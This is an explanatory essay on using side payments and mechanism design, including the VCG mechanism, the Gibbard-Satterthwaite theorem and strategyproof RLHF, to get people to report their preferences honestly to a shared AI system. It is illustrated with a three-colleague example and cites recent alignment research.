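# Can side payments make people report their preferences honestly to a shared AI system?

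## One AI system, many users, and the temptation to exaggerate

A side payment is money that a member of a group pays or receives because of a decision the group makes together. Economists study side payments in mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with writing rules for collective decisions when people's wishes are private. Their best-known scheme, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, charges each participant for the loss their presence causes the others. In the past few years, researchers have begun to apply it to AI systems, where the collective decision is how one model should behave towards many people who want different things.

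Users can settle many disagreements about AI behaviour individually. If one likes short answers and another likes long ones, each can change a setting. They need a collective decision when a single model has to serve everybody. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes hospitals in one city that want a large language model fine-tuned (trained further) for their work. The hospitals, each with its own specialties, agree on the basics but differ in emphasis. A separate model for each would cost too much and might raise privacy problems, so a provider trains one model for all of them and divides the bill.

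A shared assistant raises the same problem in everyday use. A family may ask one to plan a holiday, an example from the Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation*, or a company may give one to a whole team. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) imagine a chief executive who tells the assistant to halt development of a new product while an engineer tells it to carry on. They define the assistant's task as choosing the action with the highest weighted sum of the users' utilities, within limits set by rank and access rights. They also warn that a model without an explicit rule for settling conflicts may favour whoever words a request most assertively. That remains a hypothesis, because their tests of 26 models measured how well each one followed fixed rules about rank and access. They left the weighing of rival preferences to later work.

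The largest group is the public. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four candidate replies to each of a series of contested prompts. OpenAI compared the rankings with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and made some changes to the spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version in October 2026. In an earlier project, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), researchers gathered principles from the public on Polis, a platform for online deliberation, and fine-tuned a language model to follow them.

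### How preferences reach a model

The usual route is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) divides into three stages. First, people compare pairs of replies and mark the one they prefer. Then a reward model, a function that gives each reply a numerical score, learns to predict their choices. Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce replies that score well.

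The middle stage needs a link between scores and choices. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the common one, the Bradley-Terry model. If $r(y)$ is a person's score for reply $y$, the probability that this person picks $y$ over $z$ is

$$P(y \text{ over } z)=\frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)}+e^{r(z)}}.$$

If the scores are equal, $y$ has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen, and if $y$ leads by one point, it has a 73 per cent chance. Training finds the scores that make the choices people made most likely.

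People who can only choose between two replies can still exaggerate a lot by choosing their favourite more often than they honestly would. If someone's honest answers would favour one reply 73 times in 100, but they favour it 99 times instead, its lead as fitted by the formula grows from 1 point to about 4.6.

Ratings make exaggeration easier still. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked roughly 1,000 participants to rate criteria for a good reply on a scale from −10 to 10. The sign means "do this" or "avoid this", and the size means how much the participant cares. To score a reply, they multiply the mean rating of each criterion it meets by the fourth root of the number of raters, add up the results, and rescale the total. With sixteen raters, one person who writes 10 where an honest answer would be 4 raises the mean by 0.375 and the criterion's contribution by 0.75 before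 rescaling. Hitzig and colleagues built these scores for diagnosis and research, and their participants had nothing obvious to gain by inflating them, but people who had to live with the result would have a reason to exaggerate.

### Options, valuations and mechanisms

An *option* is one of the AI behaviours, policies or trained models that a group must choose among. A participant's *valuation* assigns every option a number, normally an amount of money, and $v_i(x)$ denotes the value of option $x$ to participant $i$. In the hospitals' case, each option is a trained model. Sun and colleagues calculate a hospital's valuation of a trained model by taking the average score of the model's replies under the hospital's own reward model and multiplying it by the number of people the hospital represents.

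Only participant $i$ knows $v_i$. The operator receives a report $\hat v_i$, which may differ from $v_i$. A *mechanism* consists of a choice rule $f$, which maps the reports to one option, and a payment rule $p$, which maps them to a charge $p_i$ for each participant. A negative charge is a rebate. When the options are trained models, Sun and colleagues call the choice rule a training rule.

Participants have *quasi-linear utility* if what they care about is the value of the chosen option minus the money they pay:

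$$u_i = v_i\big(f(\hat v)\big) - p_i(\hat v).$$

The formula lets a dollar of charges cancel exactly a dollar of value, for rich and poor alike, which is open to doubt.

Finally, a mechanism is *truthful* if honest reporting is each participant's best choice whatever the others report. In symbols, with $\hat v_{-i}$ for the reports of everyone except $i$,

$$v_i\big(f(v_i,\hat v_{-i})\big)-p_i(v_i,\hat v_{-i}) \;\ge\; v_i\big(f(\hat v_i,\hat v_{-i})\big)-p_i(\hat v_i,\hat v_{-i})$$

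for every participant, every valuation $v_i$, every alternative report $\hat v_i$ and every set of reports from the others. Economists call this property dominant-strategy incentive compatibility, and Kleine Buening and colleagues call it strategyproofness. It is a strict demand. Honesty has to be best even when the others lie, so a participant can fill in the form without guessing what anyone else will write.

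### Ana, Ben and Chloe

Three colleagues share one writing assistant. It has a single setting for all of them, which can be brief answers (option A), medium-length answers (option B) or long answers with full explanations (option C). The table gives their true valuations in dollars. A zero marks the option a person likes least. Every other figure is the most that person would pay to have that option instead of getting their least favorite free.

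| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Chloe | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| **Total** | **10** | **15** | **13** |

Option B is nobody's favourite, yet it has the highest total and is the best choice for the three together.

Suppose the operator charges nothing and picks the option with the highest reported total. If all three users are honest, B wins, which is worth 5 dollars to Ben. C is worth 8 to him, and he can make it win by reporting any value above 10 for it. If he reports 100, the reported totals for A, B and C become 10, 15 and 105. Ben gains 3, Chloe gains 1 and Ana loses 6, so the group is 2 dollars worse off than if B had won.

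Ana can respond by exaggerating too. If she reports 200 for A, then A wins, which is worth 10 to her and nothing to the other two, so the true total drops from 15 to 10. Ben can then report 1,000, and nothing in the rule stops them from going higher. By then the reports are useless for judging which option is best.

A ceiling on reports is of limited help. Suppose nobody may report more than 10. Ben can now report his honest 8 for C and claim that B is worth nothing to him. The totals for A, B and C are then 10, 10 and 13, so C wins again. Ana could raise her own figure for B to 10, which would put B ahead with 14. But Ben could then raise his figure for C to 10, bringing its total to 15, and Ana could do nothing more to change the result.

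With three options, a lie helps the liar only if it changes the choice. Fine-tuning is more sensitive, because a small change in the reports can produce a small change in the trained model. Sun and colleagues study training rules that maximize the total reported value minus a penalty for straying from the original model. They require every reward model to use a common scale, so that no group can inflate all its numbers. Even then, they prove that without payments, a group that sees some value in every reply and likes some replies better than others can always gain by misreporting, whatever the other groups report. It does this by understating the value of the reply it likes least, which shifts the trained model towards the replies it prefers.

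The best evidence on whether real people behave like Ben comes from outside AI training. In *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, Puppe and Rollmann (2021) had 120 people, in groups of five, divide 100 units of money among three projects. Each person earned more the closer the result came to an ideal split that the experimenters had assigned. In half of the sessions, the group's decision was the average of its members' proposals. Participants in those sessions voted for extreme splits, at least where the best lie was easy to find, and none of the 288 group decisions matched the outcome that honest proposals would have given. That last result slightly overstates the support for the theory, since under averaging a single small deviation is enough to prevent a match.

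People also respond to what they believe about an algorithm. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, ran an experiment with 750 people and a custom music player. They told some participants that the algorithm relied mainly on "likes" and "dislikes", and others that it relied mainly on listening time. The first group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much as the second. In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants said they adapt their behaviour in this way on the platforms they normally use. These listeners were steering their own recommendations and cheated nobody, so the result is better evidence that people notice how an algorithm learns than that they would exploit it to a colleague's disadvantage.

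*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that collecting feedback for AI training is a problem of mechanism design, because annotators become strategic once they understand the aggregation rule. A paid annotator who rates replies for an afternoon and never uses the model has little reason to study the rule, but a hospital that will work with the model for years has a strong one.

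### Strategy, noise and sabotage

A 100 in Ben's row could have other explanations. He may have mistyped, written down whatever came to mind because he had never thought about the question, or wanted the assistant to fail. Each case needs a different remedy, but the operator can't tell from the number which case it is.

Ben's report is strategic if he has a real valuation and misreports it to get an option he values more. Kleine Buening and colleagues model such a person as a labeler who answers comparisons as someone with different preferences would. They define lying by the whole pattern of answers, not single answers, because a labeler who goes back and corrects a random mistake isn't manipulating.

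Noise is unintentional. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of survey research to argue that people often answer without holding an opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. People also interpret the same word differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. A payment that removes the gain from lying does little to reduce noise, since an annotator without a preference has no true preference to report. Consistency checks, the remedy that Ghafouri and colleagues favour, catch careless annotators but miss Ben, because he will report 100 for C every time he is asked.

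Sabotage is a different problem because the saboteur wants to do damage and may not care which option wins. Some researchers assume that an adversary has corrupted a fraction of the data and look for training methods that still work. Kleine Buening and colleagues distinguish their own problem from that work. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) handles noisy and adversarial labels together by estimating how reliable each annotator is. That makes sense when annotators are trying to judge the same thing, but it helps less with Ana and Ben, who want different things and may both be perfectly reliable. Charges can make sabotage expensive, but they won't deter someone who values the damage more than the money.

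Side payments are a remedy for the strategic case. Ben's lie earns him 3 dollars, so a rule that charged him at least 3 dollars more under C than under B would take away the gain. But the operator sees neither the 8 nor the 5, and has to set the charges in advance for every valuation Ben might have. Can any system of charges or rebates keep the mechanism truthful while the operator picks the option with the highest total? If one can, it requires participants to pay money they may not get back. It also assumes that Ana, Ben and Chloe each act alone and under one name, and that a sum in dollars captures how much each of them cares about what the assistant does.

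## What honest reporting costs without payments

An operator can get honest reports from Ana, Ben and Chloe without charging anyone by letting one of them decide. If Ben chooses the setting, he has no reason to lie, and neither do the other two, because the operator ignores their reports. Ben picks option C, the long answers, which is worth 13 dollars to the three together. Ana would have picked A, worth 10 dollars, and none of the three would pick B, even though it is worth 15.

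### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that, under broad conditions, nothing but dictatorship will do. Their theorem is about rules that turn people's rankings of the options into a choice. Endriss (2023), in *Strategic Manipulation in Voting*, gives the textbook version, which has four conditions:

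- There are at least three options.
- Participants may hold any ranking of them.
- The rule is deterministic, so the same reports always produce the same choice.
- Every option is attainable, meaning that some set of reports makes it win.

Under these conditions, every truthful rule is a dictatorship: one participant always gets their favourite, whatever the others report.

The case of two people shows why. Once Ana has reported, Ben's possible reports give him a menu of outcomes, and a truthful rule must give him his favourite from that menu. Ana's favourite is always on it, because a truthful rule that can reach every option has to choose one that everybody ranks first. Suppose that Ana ranks the options A, C, B, and that the menu holds A and B but not C. If Ben ranks them C, B, A, he gets B, which Ana likes least. If she had put C first, C would have won by agreement, and she prefers C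 to B. She therefore gains by lying, so a truthful rule can't produce this menu. Similar comparisons rule out every other menu except two: one that holds only Ana's favourite, which makes her the dictator, and one that holds every option, which makes Ben the dictator. Larger groups need a longer proof, but the result is the same.

The theorem doesn't hold when there are only two options, because majority voting is then truthful. Voting against your favourite can only help the other option. Asking for numbers instead of rankings doesn't avoid the theorem, because Gibbard's 1973 paper also covers schemes in which people do something other than fill in a ranking, as Vlek explains in *Allan Gibbard*.

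### Letting chance decide

A rule can also use the reports to set each option's probability of winning. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) proved that every truthful rule of this kind that uses rankings without ties is a lottery over two types of scheme. In a "unilateral" scheme, only one person's report affects the outcome, and a "duple" scheme can choose only between two fixed options.

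One of his examples is to draw a ballot from a hat and adopt its first choice. For our three colleagues, this picks A one time in three and C otherwise, worth 12 dollars on average. Another is to draw two options from the hat and hold a majority vote between them. B beats A, and C beats both, so the average is about 13.67 dollars. That is better than letting Ben decide, but the rule would reject A whenever the draw left it out, even if all three had ranked A first.

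If we insist that an option everyone ranks first must win, the only truthful rule left is to draw a ballot from a hat, possibly with unequal chances for different people. Economists call this a random dictatorship. The result holds even if people report how strongly they feel. Aanund Hylland proved this in an unpublished paper, and Dutta, Peters and Sen (2005) gave a simpler proof in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*. They illustrate the drawback with 1,000 people who all have different favourites but agree on the second-best option, which a random dictatorship never chooses. Likewise, it never chooses B, the second choice of Ana, Ben and Chloe. Dutta and colleagues also found other truthful rules for people whose strengths of preference come in steps of a minimum size, but those rules converge on random dictatorship as the steps shrink.

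### What one dishonest labeler can do to RLHF

Kleine Buening and colleagues bring the problem to AI training. In their model, $k$ labelers each compare $n$ pairs of replies. A reply $a$ to a prompt $s$ has $d$ known numerical features, collected in a vector $\phi(s,a)$, and labeler $i$'s reward is a weighted sum of them:

$$r_i(s,a)=\langle \theta_i,\phi(s,a)\rangle .$$

The vector $\theta_i$ holds the labeler's private weights. The goal is the policy with the highest average reward across the labelers.

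Suppose the features are detail and warmth. One labeler cares only about detail, with weights (1, 0), and the other only about warmth, with weights (0, 1). Reply $a$ has features (½, ½) and reply $b$ has (¾, 0). Honest labels give $a$ a total of 1 and $b$ a total of ¾, so $a$ wins and the detail lover gets ½. But if the detail lover pretends to dislike warmth and reports weights (1, −1), the totals become ½ and ¾. Now $b$ wins, and the detail lover gets ¾. This lie succeeds against Pessimistic Social Welfare, an algorithm designed to maximize total reward. With slightly different weights for the other labeler, it also succeeds against MaxMin-RLHF, which is designed to maximize the reward of whoever is worst off.

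A single liar can do far more damage than that. In a version of Kleine Buening and colleagues' worst case with round numbers, one labeler cares only about humour and everybody else cares only about accuracy. Nobody cares about a third feature, say indentation. Reply $a$ is accurate and worth 0.9999 in total. Reply $b$ has a lot of indentation and a little humour, which is worth 0.01 to the humour lover. The humour lover pretends to care only about indentation, with a weight as large as everyone else's weights for accuracy combined. This puts $b$ just ahead of $a$, so the liar gains 0.01 while the true total falls by 99 per cent.

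Could a better algorithm prevent this and still do well by the group? In general it can't. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that for any truthful RLHF algorithm without payments, there are preferences for which the average reward falls short of the best achievable by at least

$$\frac{k-1}{k},$$

on a scale where a labeler's favourite reply is worth 1. Equivalently, the algorithm may get as little as $1/k$ of the best achievable welfare. Collecting more data doesn't help.

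The proof turns an election into a training problem. There is one prompt, and each candidate reply has its own feature, so the weights can express any ranking. Each labeler values their first choice at 1, their second at just under 1, and the rest at almost nothing. A deterministic truthful algorithm then acts as a truthful voting rule, so by the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem it either always picks the favourite of one labeler, the dictator, or only ever picks from the same two replies. Suppose there are three labelers, and the dictator's second choice is the other two's favourite, while the dictator's favourite is almost worthless to them. Picking the dictator's favourite gives a total value of about 1, while picking the dictator's second choice would give almost 3. An algorithm limited to two replies does even worse when neither is among any labeler's top two.

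For algorithms that randomize, the proof as written has a gap. It relies on a theorem from Gibbard's *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (1978), which covers schemes where each player has finitely many strategies. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe the theorem as leaving only mixtures of dictatorships and fixed pairs, but where they say dictatorships, Gibbard says "unilateral" schemes, which are a broader class. A unilateral scheme might toss a coin between one person's first and second choices. The proof's test case gives every labeler a different favourite and the same second choice, so the coin toss picks that shared reply half the time and gets more than half of the best total, however many labelers there are.

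Even then, the coin toss falls back to about $1/k$ if the shared reply is everyone's third choice, valued almost as highly as their first two, because it never picks that reply. By Hylland's theorem, any algorithm that always chooses a reply when everyone ranks it first must be a random dictatorship, so it has the same problem. That leaves randomized algorithms that sometimes pass over a reply everyone ranks first. *Truthful approximations to range voting* (2013) points out that nobody has an equivalent of Gibbard's description for rules that use strength of preference.

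The bound is also a worst case. Even if Ana is the dictator, our three colleagues get 10 of a possible 15 dollars, or two-thirds, while the theorem allows for a share as low as one-third.

### Why a median resists exaggeration

These results all depend on the assumption that people can rank the options in any order. But people usually have an ideal length for an answer, and like an answer less the further it is from that length. Economists call such preferences single-peaked.

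Suppose a slider for answer length replaces the assistant's three settings, and Ana's ideal is 100 words, Chloe's 340 and Ben's 400. If the operator takes the average, honest reports give 280 words, but Ben can raise that to exactly 400 by reporting 760. If the operator takes the median, honest reports give 340, and reporting 760 doesn't help Ben because Chloe is still in the middle. He can move the median only by reporting less than 340, which takes it further from his ideal. Chloe already gets her ideal length, and Ana can't lower the median, though she would make the answers even longer by reporting more than 340.

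Saporiti and Tohmé prove in *Single-Crossing, Strategic Voting and the Median Choice Rule* that the median also resists coordinated lies by groups when preferences are "single-crossing". Roughly, this means that people can stand in a line so that, for any two options, everyone who prefers one is to the left of everyone who prefers the other.

The median doesn't depend on how strongly people feel, though. With the original three settings, the favourites are A, C and C, so the median is C and the group is 2 dollars worse off than with B. The median would still be C if Ana valued A at a million dollars.

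### A median for reward models

Kleine Buening and colleagues regard payments as often impractical, and they build their alternative on the median. Their algorithm, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, works as follows:

1. For each labeler, find the weights that make that person's answers most likely (the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE).
2. Around each estimate, draw a region that very probably contains the weights behind the answers.
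3. Pick one point from each labeler's region and take the median separately for each feature. Do this for every possible combination of points, which gives a set of plausible medians.
4. Score each policy by the plausible median that makes it look worst, and choose the policy with the best score.

The guarantee also requires that the average features the available policies can produce fill a box (a hyperrectangle), so that the developer can turn each feature up or down without affecting the others. The best policy then turns a feature all the way up if its median weight is positive and all the way down if it is negative. Because only the sign of the median matters, a labeler who exaggerates a positive weight doesn't change the policy when the median is already positive.

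If the algorithm knew the reported weights exactly, it would be truthful. In practice it sees $n$ noisy answers per labeler, and an error can flip a sign, so people have a small incentive to exaggerate as insurance. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the most that labeler $i$ can gain by lying is of order

$$\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where $\kappa_i$ is smaller the better the labeler's comparisons cover the whole range of possible policies. Four times as many comparisons halve the possible gain. The shortfall in average reward is at most of order

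$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}+\kappa^{*}k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where $\kappa^{*}$ measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy. Adding labelers shrinks one term and inflates the other. With four times as many labelers, each must answer sixteen times as many comparisons just to keep the second term where it was.

I see two reasons for caution. First, the achievable combinations of text features rarely form a box, since no model can make an answer both as short and as thorough as possible. When features trade off against each other, the sizes of the reported weights affect the result again, and so does exaggerating them. Second, the proof treats the median of a large group as nearly equal to its average, which is right for symmetric preferences but not for lopsided ones. Suppose two-thirds of labelers give a feature a weight of 1 and the rest give it −3. However many labelers there are in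 those proportions, the median is 1 and the average is −⅓, so the algorithm turns the feature up when the group would be better off with it turned down.

The algorithm is therefore safest where opinion is roughly balanced around its average.

### Voting on one pair of replies at a time

Ordinary RLHF can also come close to a truthful rule if labelers can misstate only which reply they prefer and not how strongly. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues proved this in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (August 2026) for RLHF that fits a single model to everyone's pooled labels. They treat the model's work as a long series of prompts with two candidate replies each, and assume that a person's benefits add up across prompts.

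Under voting by issues, people vote separately on each prompt, and an extra vote for a reply never makes the model less likely to give it. Voting honestly is then each person's best strategy. Each vote has only two options, so the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply. A person's total benefit is the sum of their benefits from each prompt, so nobody can gain by voting dishonestly on one prompt to get a better result on another.

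If training and deployment use the same mix of prompts, RLHF approaches such a rule as labelers come closer to always choosing the reply they prefer. If each labeler also has the same weight on every prompt, the model serves each person as well, on average, as a random dictatorship that answers every prompt the way a randomly drawn labeler would.

Real labelers waver, which leaves them room to exaggerate. Suppose three labelers have equal weight on a single prompt, and one prefers a reply by one point and so would honestly choose it 73 per cent of the time. By choosing it every time, this labeler raises the model's probability of giving it by 9 percentage points. Someone who would honestly choose it 99 per cent of the time can add only a third of a percentage point. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that overstating the strength of a preference always benefits labelers who waver, but that the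 gap between RLHF and the truthful vote shrinks exponentially as labelers become more decisive. Exaggeration is also limited here. Ben could go from 100 to 1,000 and beyond, but a labeler can do no more than choose the same reply every time, and if everyone does that, the result is the vote.

A vote still ignores how much people care. Suppose one person in ten would gain 100 dollars from a reply, while the other nine would each gain 1 dollar from the alternative. Following a labeler chosen at random yields a total of 18.10 dollars on average, compared with 100 dollars from always choosing the first reply. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this rule, called random dictatorship, can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible welfare when a minority cares intensely and the majority cares little. They didn't find that pattern in four sets of real judgments, about kidney allocation,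 food donations, chatbot replies and trolley problems, and the loss there was limited. Even so, some of the 2,387 people who judged chatbot replies would have been better off with a model that chose between replies at random.

To see that B is better than C for our three colleagues, the operator has to know how much each of them would gain or lose. A vote between B and C doesn't reveal those amounts, and if a form asks for them, people have a reason to exaggerate and lose nothing by doing so. To discourage this, the operator has to make people give up something when they exaggerate, either money, as under the VCG mechanism, or tokens from a fixed budget.

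## The VCG payment, step by step

The VCG mechanism charges Ben 5 dollars if option C wins and nothing if B wins. C is worth only 3 dollars more to him than B, so making C win would leave him 2 dollars worse off than if B won. The operator can set these prices without knowing Ben's valuation, because they depend only on what Ana and Chloe report.

### Where the payment comes from

The idea began with auctions. In *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), William Vickrey proposed that a seller collect sealed bids, sell to the highest bidder and charge the winner the second-highest bid. Suppose a painting is worth 100 dollars to a collector, and the rival bids are 80 and 50. If the collector bids 100, they win and pay 80. A bid of 90 wouldn't lower the price, and a bid of 70 would lose a painting they could have bought for 80. A bid above 100 would change the outcome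 only by beating a rival who also bid above 100, and the collector would then pay more than the painting is worth to them. The 80-dollar payment also equals the value the other bidders lose because the collector takes part, since the painting would otherwise have gone to someone who valued it at 80.

Vickrey also described a more general scheme for markets with only a few buyers and sellers. A public agency would collect everyone's supply and demand curves, work out the best set of trades, and calculate each trader's terms from the curves the others had reported. He doubted anyone would try it, because the agency would have to pay the sellers more than it received from the buyers.

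Ten years later, Edward Clarke's *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods* (1971) applied the same principle to goods that a whole group shares. If people pay in proportion to what they say such a good is worth to them, they have a reason to understate its value. Clarke instead based each person's charge on everyone else's reports. The three colleagues face a similar problem because they also have to share one decision.

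In *Incentives in Teams* (1973), Theodore Groves considered a large company whose head office relies on reports from division managers. Each manager keeps their division's profit, and the head office also pays them the profit it expects the rest of the company to make, minus a constant. A manager who misleads the head office to help their own division therefore loses whatever the lie costs the other divisions. Groves's paper cites neither Vickrey nor Clarke, although economists now name the mechanism after all three.

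### The procedure

For a group that has to choose one option, the operator does the following:

1. Collect a reported valuation from every participant.
2. Add up the reported values for each option and choose the option with the highest total.
3. For each participant in turn, leave out that person's report and find the option with the highest total for the others.
4. Charge the participant the difference between what the others would have got from that option and what they get from the one that won, both measured by the others' own reports.

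If Ana, Ben and Chloe are honest, B wins with a total of 15 dollars. Without Ana, the best option for Ben and Chloe would be C, which is worth 13 dollars to them. B is worth 9 dollars to them, so Ana pays the difference of 4 dollars. Without Ben, A and B would tie, each worth 10 dollars to Ana and Chloe. They already get 10 dollars from B, so Ben pays nothing. Without Chloe, B would still win, so she pays nothing either. Only Ana pays, because only her report makes the others worse off.

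The same calculation gives each person a price for every option, whether or not it wins. The table shows the person's true valuation minus that price.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 − 13 = −3 | 6 − 4 = 2 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Ben | 0 − 0 = 0 | 5 − 0 = 5 | 8 − 5 = 3 |
| Chloe | 0 − 1 = −1 | 4 − 0 = 4 | 5 − 3 = 2 |

Ana can still get A chosen by reporting 200 for it, but she would then pay 13 dollars for something worth 10 to her, losing 3 dollars instead of gaining 2. If Ben reports 100 for C, he pays 5 dollars and gains 3, compared with 5 if he had reported honestly. Reporting 1,000 instead of 100 would change nothing, because his own report isn't used to calculate his payment.

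At these prices, all three people do best with B. The figures in Ana's row are the group totals of 10, 15 and 13 with 13 subtracted from each. Ben's are the same totals minus 10, and Chloe's are the totals minus 11, so ranking the options by any one person's figures gives the same order as ranking them by the group totals. Clarke pointed out the same agreement in his scheme, where people choose separately at different prices but all ask for the same quantity. Ma, Meir and Parkes (2018), in *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities*, explain that in every truthful mechanism without randomness, the others' reports fix a person's prices, and the winning option is the best one for each person at their own prices.

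### The general formula and the proof

In symbols, the VCG choice rule picks

$$f(\hat v)\in\arg\max_x \sum_i \hat v_i(x),$$

and the payment from step 4 is

$$p_i(\hat v)=\max_x\sum_{j\neq i}\hat v_j(x)-\sum_{j\neq i}\hat v_j\big(f(\hat v)\big).$$

The first term is what the others could have had without participant $i$, and the second is what they get. Only the second term matters for honesty. The operator can replace the first with any amount $h_i(\hat v_{-i})$ that doesn't depend on $i$'s own report, which gives the general Groves form:

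$$p_i(\hat v)=h_i(\hat v_{-i})-\sum_{j\neq i}\hat v_j\big(f(\hat v)\big).$$

To prove that every mechanism of this form is truthful, suppose option $x$ wins. Participant $i$'s utility is then

$$v_i(x)+\sum_{j\neq i}\hat v_j(x)-h_i(\hat v_{-i}).$$

Participant $i$ can't change $h_i$ or the others' reports, so $i$ can gain only by steering the operator towards an $x$ that makes the sum of the first two terms larger. The operator chooses the $x$ that maximizes $\hat v_i(x)+\sum_{j\neq i}\hat v_j(x)$. If $i$ reports honestly, $\hat v_i=v_i$, so the operator maximizes the same sum that $i$ wants to maximize, and no other report can do better. This holds even if the others lie, because the argument uses their reports and not their true valuations.

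The proof assumes that utility is quasi-linear and that the operator finds the option with the highest total. If the operator chooses an option with a lower total, a participant may be able to steer the search towards a better one by lying.

Honesty is never worse than lying, but it isn't always strictly better. If Ben reports 9 for C instead of 8, B still wins and he still pays nothing, but Ana's bill rises from 4 dollars to 5 because C now appears to be worth 14 to the other two. Vickrey noticed that in his own scheme, a false report that leaves the trades unchanged costs the trader nothing but can change what others receive. Ben has no selfish reason to lie in this way, but he might do it out of spite. Lies that several people plan together are a more serious problem.

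The simplest choice of $h_i$ is zero. The operator then pays Ana 9 dollars, Ben 10 and Chloe 11, each payment being the total value that the other two people get from B. Including their own value from B, each person ends up with 15 dollars, the group's total value, and the operator pays out 30 dollars. Nisan's textbook chapter *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* gives this expense as the reason for preferring Clarke's choice, the first term of the VCG payment. With Clarke's choice, the operator never pays anyone, since the others can't get more from the winning option than from the one that is best for them.

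### What participants can fall back on

A mechanism is *individually rational* if an honest participant never ends up worse off than a stated fallback. Truthfulness doesn't guarantee this. If the operator added a flat fee of 3 dollars to Ana's bill, honesty would still be her best strategy, but she would end up a dollar worse off than if she had got C for free. Some designers deliberately don't require individual rationality. Guo (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision*, looks for the $h_i$ that leaves a group with as much of its money as possible, and requires only that the operator never run a deficit.

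Clarke's $h_i$ does give participants some protection. Let $a$ be the winning option and $b$ the option that the others would have chosen without $i$. An honest participant's utility is

$$v_i(a)+\sum_{j\neq i}\hat v_j(a)-\sum_{j\neq i}\hat v_j(b)\;\ge\; v_i(b),$$

because $a$ has the highest total when $i$'s valuation is included, so its total is at least as high as that of $b$. In words, nobody does worse than by staying silent, paying nothing and accepting what the others choose. Ma and colleagues call this "voluntary participation". They reserve "individual rationality" for a weaker promise, that nobody does worse than by getting their worst option free. For Chloe, the difference is 4 dollars. If she stayed silent the others would choose B, which is worth 4 to her, while her worst option is worth nothing.

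Both fallbacks assume that there will be a shared assistant. Ana can withdraw her report, but she still has to work with whatever setting Ben and Chloe choose. In other uses of VCG, people who stay out are unaffected. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026) consider households that a grid operator pays to shift their electricity use. They prove that their mechanism is approximately individually rational by assuming that people bear no cost when they have no part in the allocation. That assumption is reasonable for a household that isn't asked to shift its use, but much less so for someone whose colleagues, doctor or employer has adopted an AI system.

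A natural alternative is to compare each person's position with their position before the system. Suppose the three colleagues don't yet have an assistant, and their employer could buy one for 10 dollars. It would be worth 8 dollars to Ben and 5 to Chloe, but Ana would pay 5 dollars to avoid it. The total value is 8 dollars, less than the price, so the employer doesn't buy it. Without Ana, the total would have been 13 dollars, and the purchase would have produced a gain of 3 dollars. Under Clarke's rule, Ana therefore pays 3 dollars and is otherwise in the same position as before.

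Ana is 2 dollars better off than if the assistant had been imposed on her, but 3 dollars worse off than before anyone suggested buying it. Fryxell objects to this kind of result in *A Solution to the Public Good Provision Problem*. He shows that Clarke's mechanism violates even the weak principle that nobody should pay if nothing is produced.

The operator can protect Ana by setting $h_i$ to the value that the others would get if nothing changed. Then nobody pays when the employer decides against the purchase. But this protection is expensive when the purchase goes ahead. Suppose Ana would give only 1 dollar to be spared the assistant, so the total value is 12 and the employer buys it. The formula now charges Ben 6 dollars and Chloe 3, and it pays Ana 3. Each of them ends up 2 dollars better off than before the purchase, but the employer collects only a net 6 dollars towards the price of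 10 and has to find the other 4 elsewhere. Nisan finds a similar shortfall when VCG is used for public projects such as bridges, and describes it as unavoidable.

Some people affected by an AI system never report their preferences. Suppose a client reads what the three colleagues write with their assistant, and would pay 3 dollars to have long answers instead of medium-length or brief ones. Counting the client would bring C's total to 16 dollars, enough to beat B, but nobody asks the client, so B wins. Ana's bill of 4 dollars covers the loss to Ben and Chloe but not the loss to the client. Patients of the hospitals that share a fine-tuned model are in a similar position, unless each hospital reports what the model is worth to its patients as well as to its staff.

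Clarke's scheme includes people who report nothing. Society assigns everyone a share of the cost in advance, possibly through a court. Anyone who doesn't report is treated as valuing the good at their assigned share, and still has to pay. A government can impose such a charge through taxes, but a company that trains a model usually can't bill people who have never signed up. It could count them without charging them, but it would then have to guess what they want, and the mechanism provides no way to check the guess.

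### Privacy, influence and understanding

Honest participants have to tell the operator what every option is worth to them, and the prices reveal some of this information to the others. If Ana sees that A, B and C would cost her 13, 4 and 0 dollars, she can work out that Ben and Chloe together value C at 13 dollars more than A and 4 dollars more than B. In a group of two, she would learn how much more the other person values one option than another.

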